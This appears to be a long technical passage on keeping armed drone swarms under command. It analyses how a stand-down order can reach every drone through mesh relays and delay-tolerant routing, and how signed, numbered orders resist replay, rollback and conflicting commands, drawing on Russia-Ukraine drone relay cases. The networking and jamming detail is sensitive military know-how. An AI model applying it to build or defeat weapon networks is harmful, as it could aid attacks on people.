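Varadharajan and colleagues handle failures by giving robots different roles. A "root" robot anchors the network, and "workers" travel to distant targets. When a worker nears the limit of its radio range, it calls a spare robot to act as a relay, or "networker". A relay that nears its own limit calls another. Each relay keeps its spacing by moving closer to its neighbours when the gap grows and away when it shrinks.

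The robots also pass lists of members up and down each chain. If a relay fails, the robots on either side use the lists to identify the robots beyond it, and move towards each other until the chain is reconnected. If the root runs short of robots, it breaks up the chain with the fewest members and uses them elsewhere. In an armed swarm, a relay could be carrying a stand-down order when its chain is broken up, so the software should let it pass the order on before assigning it a new role.

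### Testing the repairs

Varadharajan and colleagues tested their method on simulated ground robots in an arena ten metres square. The robots had a radio range of two metres and had to reach four targets while keeping a chain of relays back to the root. The researchers ran each set-up 35 times. With 20 robots and a single chain to each target, the median time was 140 seconds. With 80 robots and four chains to each target, it was about 121 seconds, so the extra links did not slow the robots down.

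The researchers then made relays in swarms of 40 and 80 robots stop communicating at random. Median times hardly changed when the chance of failure was 20 percent or less, but at 70 percent they rose to about 207 seconds for 40 robots and 213 for 80. The researchers concluded that the robots could still reach their targets with up to 70 percent of relays failing, although some runs failed.

The experiment supports using spare relays, but a swarm of aircraft faces harder conditions. The simulated robots could stop and wait for a chain to re-form, which a fixed-wing drone cannot do. The simulation also left out hills and jamming, so any two robots that were close enough had a link. The researchers timed how long the robots took to reach their targets, so a chain could break without counting as a failure, even for the many seconds it would take to delay a stand-down order.

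Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist and government adviser, makes an even stronger claim about Russian drones in flight, that the remaining ones can still relay information after Ukraine destroys 80 percent of them, Euromaidan Press reports. This is an expert's judgement rather than a test result, and whether it holds depends on the network's layout. If any one of ten drones can bridge a gap alone, the chance that at least one survives 80 percent losses is about 89 percent. If the order has to pass through three particular drones, the chance that all three survive is less than 1 percent.

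### The price of a connected swarm

Using drones as relays leaves fewer to search. Suppose the far end of the strip is 120 kilometres from the station and each radio reaches 20 kilometres. An order needs six hops to get there, so five of the 19 drones must act as relays to keep one searcher in contact. A second path with no shared relays takes another five, which leaves nine drones free to search. The relays can still watch the ground below them, but they cannot move to where searching would be most useful.

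Relays also have to transmit, which can reveal where they are. Militarnyi's *Pluton System Now Can Detect Mesh Networks of Russian Geran and Gerbera* (2026) reports that a drone-detection system can now pick up the signals between Russian drones. An enemy who finds a relay has good reason to attack it. Russian operators have steered small Molniya attack drones through larger Gerbera drones, and Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types* notes that shooting down the Gerbera cuts the Molniyas off from their operators. In a swarm with only one relay path, shooting down one relay could also keep a cease-fire order from reaching any drone beyond it.

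A commander may order radio silence to keep an attack secret or to protect the drones and the control station. Kinsler and colleagues describe a dilemma in which each drone can get information from the others by listening, at no risk, but takes a risk and gains no information by transmitting. If every drone only listens, they can no longer act together. Passing messages over several short hops reduces the power each drone needs, but it works only if the drones in between also transmit.

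Long silences also make it harder to resume contact. In the model used by Kinsler and colleagues, drones aim their messages at one another, and each drone's estimate of where the others are becomes less accurate until a new message arrives. If that accuracy halved every ten minutes, an eighth of it would remain after half an hour. A drone that then receives a stand-down order may not know where to aim it to relay it to the others.

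One compromise is to let drones break radio silence only to relay a stand-down order. By then, their main reason for hiding, which was to carry out the attack, no longer applies. They could still come under fire if the enemy has not heard about the cease-fire or does not respect it, but staying silent would let cut-off members keep attacking.

### Drone relays in the Russia-Ukraine war

Russian drones have relayed signals for one another in combat since 2025. Most of the evidence concerns the Gerbera, a cheap foam decoy, and the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* explains that a standard Geran-2 flies to a fixed target that its crew programmed before launch. If the drone carries a camera and a mesh modem, a radio that can also relay signals for other drones, an operator can watch its video and change its course.

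The modems are the most solid evidence. Luftlage dates the first images of recovered Geran-2s with mesh modems to around mid-2025. In November 2025, Beskrestnov published photographs of modems from a second manufacturer, which Ukrainians had taken from several Shaheds (Haladei, 2025, *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control*). Militarnyi's *Russians Supplied with Chinese Radio Modems for Geran-5 Kamikaze Drones* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence later described a Chinese XK-F358 modem in the larger, jet-powered Geran-5.

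Identifying the exact model has proved harder. Zayakin and Ryan X (2026), in *China's drone modem pipeline*, examined a modem from a Gerbera and matched it to the manual and factory video of a similar device, the XK F-359. They concluded that Ukrainian intelligence, among others, had mislabelled the modem. Posing as a Russian military supplier, their team obtained an invoice for 500 modems at about $2.87 million. The invoice shows that the Chinese manufacturer was willing to sell the modems, but not that it delivered them. The range of "hundreds of kilometers" that Militarnyi quotes for the XK-F358 is the manufacturer's claim, not a measurement from the war.

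The networks' range is partly inferred. The Kyiv research group KI Insights estimates that Russian operators can control drones at 150 to 175 kilometres, about twice the distance of a year earlier, according to dev.ua. The group cites a strike on July 17, 2026, about 125 kilometres from Russian-held territory. It also studied online auctions of captured equipment, Texty.org.ua reports. The auctions include only what Ukrainians recovered and sold, so they don't establish what share of Russian drones carry modems.

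Long distance alone does not prove that other drones relayed the signal. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Builds “Drone Relay Chains” to Hit Ukraine’s Rear Areas* quotes Beskrestnov as saying that ground antennas can reach a drone directly at up to 220 kilometres if it flies very high. That fits the horizon formula, which gives a minimum height of about 2,900 metres for that distance. The direct link should fail when the drone dives towards its target, so live video from the last seconds of an attack is stronger evidence of a relay. A hit without such video is weaker evidence, because some drones in this war can steer themselves on to a target after losing their link.

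Russia released video of that kind on September 29, 2026, from an attack on a business center in Kyiv. Beskrestnov told Ukrainians that a Geran-5 had hit the building while a second jet drone circled at almost three kilometres, filming and relaying the first drone's signal. The height makes this plausible, but the video does not show which aircraft carried the signal. A few days later, NV's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv* (2026) reported Beskrestnov's suspicion that Russia had also hidden relays inside the city. This was also an inference, as he had not found any relays there.

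Analysts face the same problem with other attacks. Beskrestnov attributed a strike on a bus of miners on February 1, 2026, which killed at least 12 people, to Shaheds linked by mesh modems. For an attack on a train five days earlier, he considered both a mesh network and the satellite service Starlink possible. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes both cases and adds that Russia would have to keep many modem-equipped drones in the air at once to match what it had achieved with Starlink. SpaceX cut off Russia's unauthorized Starlink terminals in February 2026.

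Ground relays are also in dispute. In February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that Ukraine had eliminated the northern mesh network, and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine destroys guidance network for Shahed drones from Belarus* (2026) linked the network to relays in Belarus. In June President Volodymyr Zelensky spoke of at least four Russian relay stations in Belarus. He said they had stopped working after a Ukrainian warning but might still be in place, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky* (2026). By October, 24 Kanal reported, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman was saying that relays in Belarus were possible but still needed official proof, while Minsk denied they were there.

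Ukraine has its own relay drones, including one described in Militarnyi's *Digital Communications and Video Frequency Selection* (2026), and is trying to disrupt Russia's networks. In April, Beskrestnov said that electronic warfare did not always work against drones with mesh modems (Levytska, 2026, *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones*). By November, Ukraine had set up a large system in Kyiv to jam remotely controlled Shaheds (Safronov, 2026, *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*). Jamming can spare a building by preventing the operator from aiming the drone, but it also prevents the operator from calling off the attack, and a Geran-2 that loses its link may still fly on to a target set before launch.

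## Passing an order on when no complete path exists

Mesh relaying cannot reach drones that a network partition has cut off from the control station. Another drone can still store the order and pass it on when it comes within radio range of them, a method called store-and-forward. Delivery time then depends on when drones meet, and can be minutes or hours, compared with less than a second over a mesh.

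### Paths over time

Suppose control station A has contact with drone B at 10:00, and drone B meets drone C at 10:20. A and C are never connected at any one moment, yet an order issued at 9:55 reaches C at 10:20. If the same two meetings happen in reverse order, with B meeting C at 10:00 and A at 10:20, C does not receive the order, because B does not yet have it when they meet.

The order needs a path over time, a series of contacts in which no contact ends before the order reaches the drone that has to pass it on. Small timing errors can break such a path. Silva, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Control on the Broadcast of Information in Stochastic Networks*, warn of severe delays when the links along a planned route appear out of order. For example, if drones fly loops that repeat every hour, drone B might be due to pass the station at 10:10 and drone C at 10:12. If jamming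 blocked B's link to the station until 10:13, B would receive the order after passing C and couldn't deliver it until they met again at 11:12.

A path over time also runs in only one direction. In the first example, C has the order at 10:20, but its acknowledgment stays on B until B next meets the station. The commander may count C as missing long after C has stopped attacking.

Engineers call this kind of communication delay-tolerant networking. Spyropoulos, Psounis and Raghavendra (2008) list wildlife trackers, vehicles and armed forces among its users in *Efficient Routing in Intermittently Connected Mobile Networks*. They calculate that a radio sending a megabit per second can send a kilobyte 100 metres in 8 milliseconds, while a car at 65 miles an hour moves less than one metre in that time. Transmitting a message is therefore almost always faster than carrying it the same distance.

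A stand-down order is short enough for a swarm to use mesh relaying and store-and-forward at the same time, which avoids much of the switching problem described in the *White paper* survey of 2026. The station floods the order through whatever mesh exists, and every drone that receives it keeps a copy to pass on during later contacts.

Designers must then decide how much to assume about those contacts. In *Practical Routing in Delay-Tolerant Networks*, Jones, Li and Ward divide earlier work into methods that copy a message to every node, which they consider resource-intensive, and methods that rely on a known schedule of contacts.

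### Copying the order at every contact

Vahdat and Becker proposed the best-known form of copying in *Epidemic Routing for Partially-Connected Ad Hoc Networks*. When two nodes meet, the first sends a compact list of the messages it carries, and the second requests and receives the ones it lacks. They then swap roles, and each repeats the exchange with the next node it meets. A message spreads like an infection, but the lists prevent a node from receiving it twice.

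Vahdat and Becker tested the method in a simulation with 50 nodes wandering at up to 20 metres per second through an area of 1,500 by 300 metres. The nodes sent 1,980 messages, each to a single recipient. The researchers compared the results with delivery rates from an earlier study of a conventional routing method. They noted that the comparison was not entirely fair, since the conventional method needs a complete path and had been tested under heavier traffic.

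| Radio range | Delivered by conventional routing | Delivered by epidemic routing | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 98.2% | 100% | 0.2 s | 1 s |
| 100 m | 34.3% | 100% | 12.8 s | 177 s |
| 50 m | 0.9% | 100% | 153 s | 760 s |
| 25 m | 0% | 100% | 619 s | 3,758 s |
| 10 m | 0% | 89.9% | 44,830 s | 198,107 s |

(For a range of 50 metres, Vahdat and Becker also give a lower average of 111.6 seconds in their text.)

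At 25 metres, conventional routing delivered no messages and epidemic routing delivered all of them, so carrying messages works. But the average message took about ten minutes and the slowest took more than an hour. An order to the whole swarm is complete only when every member has it, so the last column is a better guide to a cease-fire than the average. It is still a rough guide, because Vahdat and Becker did not test sending one message to everybody, which they suggested as a simple extension.

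Limited storage can also keep messages from arriving. With a range of 50 metres and a limit of four handovers, all messages arrived when each node had room for 2,000, 95.2 percent arrived when it had room for 100, and 29.3 percent arrived when it had room for ten. Full nodes discarded their oldest messages first. In a swarm that exchanges hundreds of target reports, drones following this rule could delete a stand-down order before the last drone receives it. Since the order is tiny, designers can exempt it from deletion.

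### How long the order takes to reach everyone

A simple model of the spreading time starts with *N* nodes, one of which has the order. Each pair meets at random at an average rate λ, independently of all other pairs, and every meeting lasts long enough to pass the order on.

When *k* nodes have the order, *N* − *k* nodes lack it, so *k*(*N* − *k*) pairs could pass it on. The expected wait until one of those pairs meets is 1/(λ*k*(*N* − *k*)). The expected time to inform everybody is the sum of these waits from *k* = 1 to *k* = *N* − 1. Each term can be split in two:

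1/(*k*(*N* − *k*)) = (1/*N*) × (1/*k* + 1/(*N* − *k*))

Each part sums to *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*N* − 1), so the expected time is 2*H*/(λ*N*).

In the cease-fire case, *N* is 20 and *H* is about 3.55. If each pair meets once per 100 minutes on average, λ is 0.01 per minute, and the order takes an average of 35 minutes to reach all 19 drones.

Without relaying, the station would have to meet each drone itself. The expected time would be *H*/λ, or about 355 minutes, which is ten times as long as with relaying, because meeting the last drone alone takes 100 minutes on average.

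The average drone receives the order sooner than the last drone does. While *k* nodes have the order, *N* − *k* drones are waiting, so that stage adds an expected 1/(λ*k*) to their combined waiting time. The stages total 355 drone-minutes, an average of about 19 minutes per drone. Without relaying, the average would be 100 minutes.

The order spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The station takes about five minutes to meet its first drone. When ten nodes have the order, another drone gets it every minute or so. Reaching the last three drones takes ten minutes in total, because most meetings by then are between drones that already have the order. After 25 minutes, a commander could expect about 16 drones to have stopped and three to still be following an outdated order.

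A larger swarm can be faster or slower to inform. If 39 drones searched the same strip and each pair still met once per 100 minutes, the expected time would fall to 21 minutes, because more drones would carry the order. If the strip grew too, so that each drone met others only as often as before, the time would rise to 44 minutes. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989) takes a result from the mathematics of epidemics that fits this modest rise. When each node contacts one random partner per round, the time to reach everyone grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

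### Gossip and the last few drones

Demers and colleagues worked at Xerox, where several hundred servers kept copies of the same directory and every change had to reach all of them. They compared three ways of spreading a change. In the first, direct mail, the server that made the change sends it to all the others, much as a control station might try to contact each drone. This is quick, but some messages get lost. In the second, anti-entropy, every server regularly picks another at random and the two resolve any differences between their copies, which is slower but very reliable.

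In the third method, "rumor mongering", a server with an update keeps sending it to random partners until too many of them already have it. This reduces traffic, but some servers may never receive the update. The stopping rule would be unsuitable for a cease-fire, since a drone surrounded by informed neighbours could stop passing on the order just before it met one that had missed it. A swarm could use rumor mongering for speed and still compare orders at every contact until the mission ends. Drones would also have to keep a record of any cancelled authorization, so that an old copy could not reinstate it.

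Whether nodes send or request news matters most when few still lack it. Suppose a tenth of a large network is uninformed. If each informed node sends the news to one random partner per round, about 4 percent of the network still lacks it after one round and 1.6 percent after two. If each uninformed node instead requests news from a random partner, the figures are 1 percent and 0.01 percent. Requesting works better at this stage because almost any partner an uninformed node picks has the news, while an informed node seldom picks one of the few that lack it. Drones cannot choose whom they meet as freely as servers can, but this is still a reason to have both drones compare orders at each contact.

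Xerox also found that careless repetition can overload a network. Whenever two servers detected a difference between their entries, they mailed the correct entry to every server. For a directory with 300 copies, this could produce 90,000 messages in a night, and mail, file transfer and other services broke down.

### A limited number of copies

Spyropoulos and colleagues designed Spray and Wait to avoid such congestion. The sender starts with a fixed number of copies, say eight. It gives four to the first node it meets and keeps four. Each of the two then gives away half its copies, and so on until eight nodes hold one copy each. Each carrier then waits until it meets the recipient. The researchers proved that halving the copies spreads them fastest if all nodes move independently and in the same way.

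In a simulation with 30 nodes, Spray and Wait took 1.5 to 2 times as long as the best possible method while using only a handful of transmissions. It did better with heavy traffic and little bandwidth, conditions in which epidemic routing delivered less than half of its messages and nearly all of the other methods delivered more than 90 percent. Spray and Wait did badly when nodes moved only locally, because all the copies stayed in one area. A variant, Spray and Focus, lets a carrier pass its copy to a node that has met the recipient more recently. When most nodes stayed near a home area, the variant was five to six times as fast.

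These savings apply to messages with one recipient. A stand-down order for all 19 drones needs at least 19 handovers, which is the number epidemic copying already uses. Spray and Wait is more useful for acknowledgments, which all go to the station. If each drone meets the station once every 100 minutes on average, an acknowledgment carried by one drone takes an average of 100 minutes to arrive. With five carriers, the average falls to 20 minutes.

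### Noticing that an order is out of date

When two drones meet, they need to find out whether one has a newer order. Exchanging full lists every few seconds would fill the radio channel and help an enemy locate them. *The Trickle Algorithm* (Levis, Clausen and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that uses less radio traffic and was first designed for sending software updates to networks of small devices.

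In Trickle, each node divides time into intervals and, at a random moment in the second half of each, broadcasts the version number of its newest data unless it has already heard enough neighbours announce the same number. While neighbours announce the same number, the intervals double in length up to a maximum. A node that hears a newer number returns to the shortest interval, and a node that hears an older one sends the update. Trickle can resolve a disagreement in milliseconds, yet send only a few packets an hour when nothing changes. It needs 4 to 11 bytes of memory.

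A swarm could number its orders and announce the latest number in this way, but it would need different settings. In an example from Levis and colleagues, the interval starts at 100 milliseconds and can double 16 times, to about 109 minutes. Two fast drones may be in range for only 72 seconds. If both have reached 109-minute intervals, they can pass each other without either transmitting, so a drone that has the order may not pass it on.

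The gap between two broadcasts by a drone on its own can reach one and a half intervals, so guaranteeing a broadcast within 72 seconds requires a longest interval of 48 seconds or less. Eight doublings would give 25.6 seconds, or about 140 short broadcasts an hour. These would take trivial energy compared with what the drone uses to stay in the air. The main drawback is exposure, because a drone that broadcasts 140 times an hour is not keeping radio silence.

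### Sending a drone to carry the order

A commander can use message ferries instead of relying on chance meetings. These are special nodes that travel between separated groups to collect and deliver messages. The survey *Routing in Intermittently Connected Mobile Ad Hoc Networks and Delay Tolerant Networks* (2006) includes methods for controlling their movement.

Suppose a partition leaves a group of drones 60 kilometres from the control station, and every radio reaches 20 kilometres. The ferry only has to fly back and forth between points 20 and 40 kilometres from the station. At 100 kilometres an hour, each leg takes 12 minutes. If the ferry is at the near point when the commander issues the order, the group receives it 12 minutes later. If the ferry has just left that point, it must fly out, back and out again, which takes 36 minutes. Acknowledgments arrive one leg later.

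Two drones stationed permanently at those points would relay the order immediately. Using a ferry instead requires one fewer drone but delays the order by up to 36 minutes. That maximum holds only if the ferry survives and the group stays at its expected location.

The methods compare as follows for a stand-down order in the launcher search.

| Method | Delay | Copies | Radio use and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
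| Station meets each drone | 355 minutes expected for all 19 | 19 handovers, all by the station | Little, as drones only receive and acknowledge |
| Epidemic copying | 35 minutes expected for all 19 | 19 handovers | An exchange of lists at every contact |
| Rumor mongering | Fast at first, but some drones may never get the order | Up to 19 handovers | Falls as drones stop spreading the order |
| Spray and Wait | Suited to one recipient, such as the station | A number fixed in advance | Very few transmissions |
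| Trickle | Close to epidemic copying if drones broadcast during every contact | About 19, fewer if one broadcast reaches several drones | Short, regular broadcasts |
| Message ferry | 12 to 36 minutes to reach a group 60 kilometres away | One to the ferry, then one per drone or a shared broadcast | Few transmissions, but one drone's flying time |

### When drones do not meet at random

The 35-minute figure assumes that every pair meets equally often. Real search patterns keep some drones together and others apart. Suppose a ridge divides the 20 nodes into two groups of ten. Pairs within a group meet once per 50 minutes, and only one pair meets across the ridge, on average once per 200 minutes. The swarm still has 1.8 meetings per minute, down from 1.9, but after the order reaches the one drone that can pass it across, the far group waits another 200 minutes on average for its first copy.

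One isolated drone can determine how long an order takes to reach the whole swarm. If a drone searching a remote valley meets each of the others only once per 1,000 minutes, it can expect to wait another 53 minutes after every other drone has the order. If it meets only one partner, once per 100 minutes, it can expect to wait another 100 minutes after that partner gets the order, even if more drones are added elsewhere.

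Jamming breaks the assumption that meetings succeed or fail independently. If half of all contacts fail at random, the expected finishing time doubles to 71 minutes, but the order keeps spreading through the other half. If a jammer blocks every contact for the first 40 minutes, the order doesn't spread at all during that time, however often the drones meet, and the expected finishing time is 75 minutes.

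A lost drone can no longer carry the order to others, so losses can slow its spread even though fewer drones need to receive it. If ten of the 19 are shot down before the cease-fire, the order takes an expected 57 minutes to reach the survivors, instead of 35. If the only drone that links two groups crashes before passing the order on, the second group may never receive it.

Even if every assumption holds, 35 minutes is only an average. The order would take longer than that in more than two cases out of five, more than 53 minutes in about one case in 20, and more than an hour in about one in 50. The model has no maximum, since random meetings can always come later. An average is a poor guarantee for a stand-down order because the harm comes from late deliveries, and one armed drone that gets the order after 90 minutes matters more than 18 that got it after ten.

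A commander would learn more from the probability that any drone still lacks the order at a given time. Silva and colleagues designed a controller that limits this probability. Their robots shift time or power towards neighbours that still need the message, for instance by visiting them more often. The controller makes the expected number of uninformed robots shrink at a chosen rate *r*. For 20 robots, the chance that any still lacks the message after time *t* is at most 19*e*^(−*rt*). At a rate of 0.1 per minute, that chance is below 5 percent after an hour and below 1 percent after 76 minutes.

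The limit holds only if the robots can always increase their contacts enough and each learns at regular intervals which neighbours already have the message. Silva and colleagues suggest that a weak long-range link could carry that information, while the message can pass only between robots that are closer together. Under jamming, a swarm with such a link could probably send the stand-down order over it directly, because the order is short.

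### Planned meetings

Drones can also agree on their meetings in advance. Khodayi-mehr, Kantaros and Zavlanos (2018), in *Distributed State Estimation Using Intermittently Connected Robot Networks*, divide robots into small teams that separate to work and meet at agreed times and places. Every robot belongs to exactly two teams, so it carries news from one to the other. At each meeting, a team plans where and when it will meet next.

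The meetings follow a repeating schedule of steps called epochs. Teams that share a robot meet in different epochs so that the robot can attend both meetings. Let *T* be the number of epochs before the schedule repeats, and *L* the number of teams on the shortest route between the two teams that are furthest apart, counting both ends. Khodayi-mehr and colleagues proved that news from any robot reaches all the others within (*T* − 1) × *L* epochs. A robot with news waits at most *T* − 1 epochs for its next meeting, and each further team on the route adds at most another *T* − 1.

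The limit depends heavily on how the teams are chosen. Suppose the station and 19 drones form 20 teams of two, arranged in a ring. The schedule repeats every three epochs and the longest route includes 11 teams, so the limit is 22 epochs. If they instead form five teams of eight, with every two teams sharing two members, the schedule repeats every five epochs, but the longest route includes only two teams. The limit falls to eight epochs, which is 40 minutes instead of 110 if each epoch lasts five minutes. But eight members have to gather each time, which takes them away from the search and gives an enemy a larger target. The station cannot move, so its two teams would have to meet within its radio range.

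Forty minutes is slightly longer than the 35 minutes expected from random meetings, but it is a maximum. The proof requires that a chain of shared members links all the teams and that every team keeps to the schedule. The maximum is also a number of epochs, not minutes, so if wind delays one drone, its team waits and the epoch lasts longer. Khodayi-mehr and colleagues note that no team waits forever under this rule, but that assumes the late robot eventually arrives. A destroyed drone never will, so an armed swarm would need a time limit for waiting and a plan for reconnecting the teams that the drone linked.

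In simulations, eight robots tracked eight moving targets more accurately with planned meetings than with methods that kept the whole network connected. This suggests that letting drones lose contact can improve a search, provided they can reliably meet again.

### Robots that return for new requests

Planned meetings among drones help a commander only if some include the control station. *iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for exploring buildings and caves that includes such meetings. The operator sets a time limit within which everything any robot discovers must reach the operator. When two robots meet, they exchange maps, agree on their next meeting and calculate whether one of them must visit the operator first. The robot that visits delivers news from the others and collects new requests, which it passes on at later meetings.

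Six simulated robots with a radio range of 3.5 metres explored an office of 50 by 30 metres. With a limit of 120 seconds, the worst delay in information was 118 seconds, but the robots could explore only 53 percent of the office. With a limit of 240 seconds, the worst delay was 227 seconds and they explored all of it. In another test, with four robots in a cave and a stationary operator, the robots made an average of 4.7 return trips when they shared news with each other, compared with 16 when each had to report for itself.

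The same trade-off would limit an armed search. Suppose a single drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, has a radio range of 20 kilometres and must never be out of contact for more than 30 minutes. It can go no further than 45 kilometres from the station. To reach the far end of a strip, 120 kilometres from the station, and return to radio range, it would have to be out of contact for two hours.

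Tian and colleagues also timed how new requests spread, which is the closest match in this research to a late order. In a test with three robots, the first returned after 134 seconds and learned that the operator wanted a certain area explored next. It passed the request to the second robot at 176 seconds and to the third at 207. In a repeat with a different area, the times were 131, 172 and 203 seconds. In both tests, the last robot changed its plans a little over a minute after the first.

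These times are counted from when a robot reaches the operator, but a commander would count from when the order was given. The system guarantees a limit on how long information takes to reach the operator, but not on how long requests take to travel out. In the office test with the 240-second limit, robots came back at 232, 432, 588 and 762 seconds. An operator who changed the plan just after the first visit would have waited 200 seconds for a robot to take the message and begin spreading it.

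The guarantee also weakens when robots fail. In a test with six robots and a 200-second limit, Tian and colleagues disabled two of them. Each time, a neighbour waited at the agreed place, concluded that its partner had failed, and arranged new meetings without it. After the second failure, the repair took 135 seconds and some information arrived slightly late. Enemy fire would cause the same gap in an armed swarm. Its commander would have to add the repair time to any promised delay, or give the drones an authorization that expires if they miss a meeting.

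## Telling a genuine, current order from a false or outdated one

A drone that gets its orders from another drone can't check them with the commander. In the cease-fire example, the last group may receive the stand-down order from a neighbour that has carried it for 20 minutes. An enemy could have altered it on the way, or recorded an older order and sent that again. The commander may also have issued a newer one since. The receiving drone has to determine whether the order is genuine and current from the order itself and what it already has in memory.

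### What an order has to carry

Suppose the authorization before take-off is order 40, and the stand-down order 40 minutes later is order 41. Each needs six pieces of information.

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The commander at the control station | Obeying someone who has no authority over this swarm |
| Scope | All 19 drones, all attacks in the strip | Applying an order meant for another swarm or mission |
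| Sequence number | 41 | Letting an older genuine order replace a newer one |
| Start time | 40 minutes after launch | Acting too early on an order sent in advance |
| Expiry | Order 40 ends 120 minutes after launch | Using an old permission indefinitely |
| Digital signature | A number calculated from all the other fields | Accepting a forged or altered order |

The commander's computer calculates the signature with a private key that nobody else holds. Every drone carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but not make one. If anyone changes a single digit of the order, the check fails, so it doesn't matter which drone delivers it.

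An expiry time is better suited to an authorization than to a stand-down order. If a stand-down order expired before the authorization it had suspended, the drones could start attacking again without anyone having decided that they should. A stand-down order should therefore last until a later order lifts it.

MAVLink, a common message format for small drones, has a simpler check. *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes 13 extra bytes that hold a link number, a timestamp and a short signature. A receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the last message on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. According to the same document, the link number keeps an enemy from recording a genuine message, such as a request to disarm, on one channel and replaying it on another.

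These rules suit a live link but not store-and-forward, because the one-minute limit would make a drone discard an order that its neighbour had carried for 20 minutes. The neighbour could sign the order again with a new timestamp, since both ends of a MAVLink link share one secret key, but the new signature would prove only that some holder of the key had sent the order. A swarm could use this kind of check for each radio hop and put the commander's own signature inside the message.

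That signature takes up more space, but a common type is 64 bytes long and fits easily into a 200-byte order. ML-DSA-44, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, needs 2,420 bytes. Even at two megabytes per second, sending those bytes adds only about a thousandth of a second per hop.

A drone also needs to keep its record of past orders when it restarts. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, part of the manual for a widely used autopilot, warns that the stored timestamp typically reverts to an old value after a restart, because most operators switch a drone off by pulling out its battery. A drone that stored order numbers the same way could lose its record of order 41 in a restart and accept order 40 again. It should save each new number permanently before acting on the order.

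### Why a genuine order may still be out of date

If a commander issues order 40 and then order 41, the signature on order 40 remains valid. A drone can use that signature to confirm who issued order 40, but not whether it is the latest order.

Software updates have the same problem, because an old version with a known flaw still carries the maker's genuine signature. TUF's *Security*, a page from a project that designs secure update systems, describes two attacks that exploit this. In a rollback attack, someone offers a device an older version than the one it has. Sequence numbers prevent this, since a drone that holds order 41 will refuse order 40. In a freeze attack, someone keeps newer versions from arriving. A drone that never receives order 41 has nothing newer to compare order 40 with, so order 40 passes every check.

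No message format can get an order through a jammed link. An early specification of TUF says that an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and its stated aim is "not allowing an inability to update to go unnoticed". In Uptane, a related standard for vehicles, a separate role signs statements on whether anything new exists. A control station could likewise broadcast a short signed statement every five minutes, such as "the latest order is number 40". If a drone's last statement dates from minute 35, its information is 25 minutes old at minute 60. The drone still has no way to determine whether order 41 exists, but a commander can set a limit in advance on how old the statement may be before the drone must stop attacking.

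Two other attacks on TUF's list also apply to orders. A fast-forward attack inflates the version number, so genuine later versions look old. If a stolen key or a typing error produced order 9,999, the drones would ignore a genuine order 42. They could require a second signature for any large jump in the order number. A mix-and-match attack gives a device files that never belonged together. A drone might combine new rules of engagement with an old list of protected buildings, so each order should include the version number of the list it requires.

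A drone should also keep a record of expired orders. An expired authorization no longer permits an attack, but its number still helps the drone recognize older orders. VMware describes an update program that similarly needs its expired records to check the next ones.

### Orders 40, 41 and 42

Suppose the cease-fire collapses and, at minute 70, the commander issues order 42, which allows attacks again. The swarm is in three groups by then. Six drones still hold authorization 40, seven hold stand-down order 41, and six hold resumption order 42.

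At minute 80, the first two groups meet. The six drones with order 40 receive an order with a higher number, check its signature and stop attacking. At minute 90, the combined 13 drones meet the third group and receive order 42, so all 19 may attack again. The first group attacked without permission from minute 40 to minute 70 and held its fire from minute 80 to minute 90, when it was allowed to attack.

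If the first group had met the third at minute 80 instead, its drones would have gone straight from order 40 to order 42 and never stopped. The swarm would still have ended up with order 42. Numbering the orders ensures that the drones eventually agree, whichever groups meet first, as long as they keep meeting, but some drones may skip orders along the way.

Order 42 has to make sense to a drone that never received order 41. If it reads "resume, with the restrictions in order 41", that drone can't apply it. Order 42 should state the full permission, or the drone should hold its fire until it has the missing part.

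### Two orders numbered 43

Sequence numbers work because one person assigns them. Suppose a deputy on a ship can also command the swarm, and jamming cuts the ship off from the control station. The commander and deputy both have order 42. At minute 100, the commander learns of a new cease-fire and issues order 43, a stand-down. A minute later the deputy, who hasn't heard of the cease-fire, issues a different order 43, which adds supply trucks to the permitted targets. Both orders are genuine, and when drones that hold different versions meet, they can't use the number to decide which to follow.

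The Xerox system described by Demers and colleagues gives every change a unique timestamp, and a later change always replaces an earlier one. Under this rule, all the drones would agree on the deputy's order, but only because it came a minute later. There are at least four other rules for choosing between conflicting orders.

| Rule | Effect on the two orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rank wins | The commander's stand-down wins | If the senior officer were the one who hadn't heard, the attack order would win |
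| Only one person may issue orders | The deputy can't issue an order 43 | Nobody can stop the swarm if that person is dead or cut off |
| Two of three commanders must sign | Neither officer can issue an order alone | One commander in contact with the drones can't stop them |
| The most restrictive order wins | The stand-down wins | One mistaken or false order can stop the whole swarm |

A two-of-three quorum, which requires signatures from two of three commanders, prevents conflicting orders because any two pairs of commanders have at least one person in common. If each commander signs only one order with a given number, two different orders numbered 43 can't both get enough signatures. But a commander who is alone when news of a cease-fire arrives has to find another commander before anyone can stop the attack.

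Demers and colleagues note that accepting all changes at a single site avoids many problems but "suffers from centralized control". A swarm can limit that drawback by treating stops and permissions differently. Any authorized commander could issue a stop, and the swarm would follow the most restrictive order. Only one designated issuer or a quorum could allow attacks again. This prevents the worst result in the example, in which an officer who hasn't heard of the cease-fire overrides it.

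### Narrowing a rule and replacing it

An order that forbids all attacks is clearly the most restrictive, but rules of engagement are harder to rank, because two sets can each allow something the other forbids.

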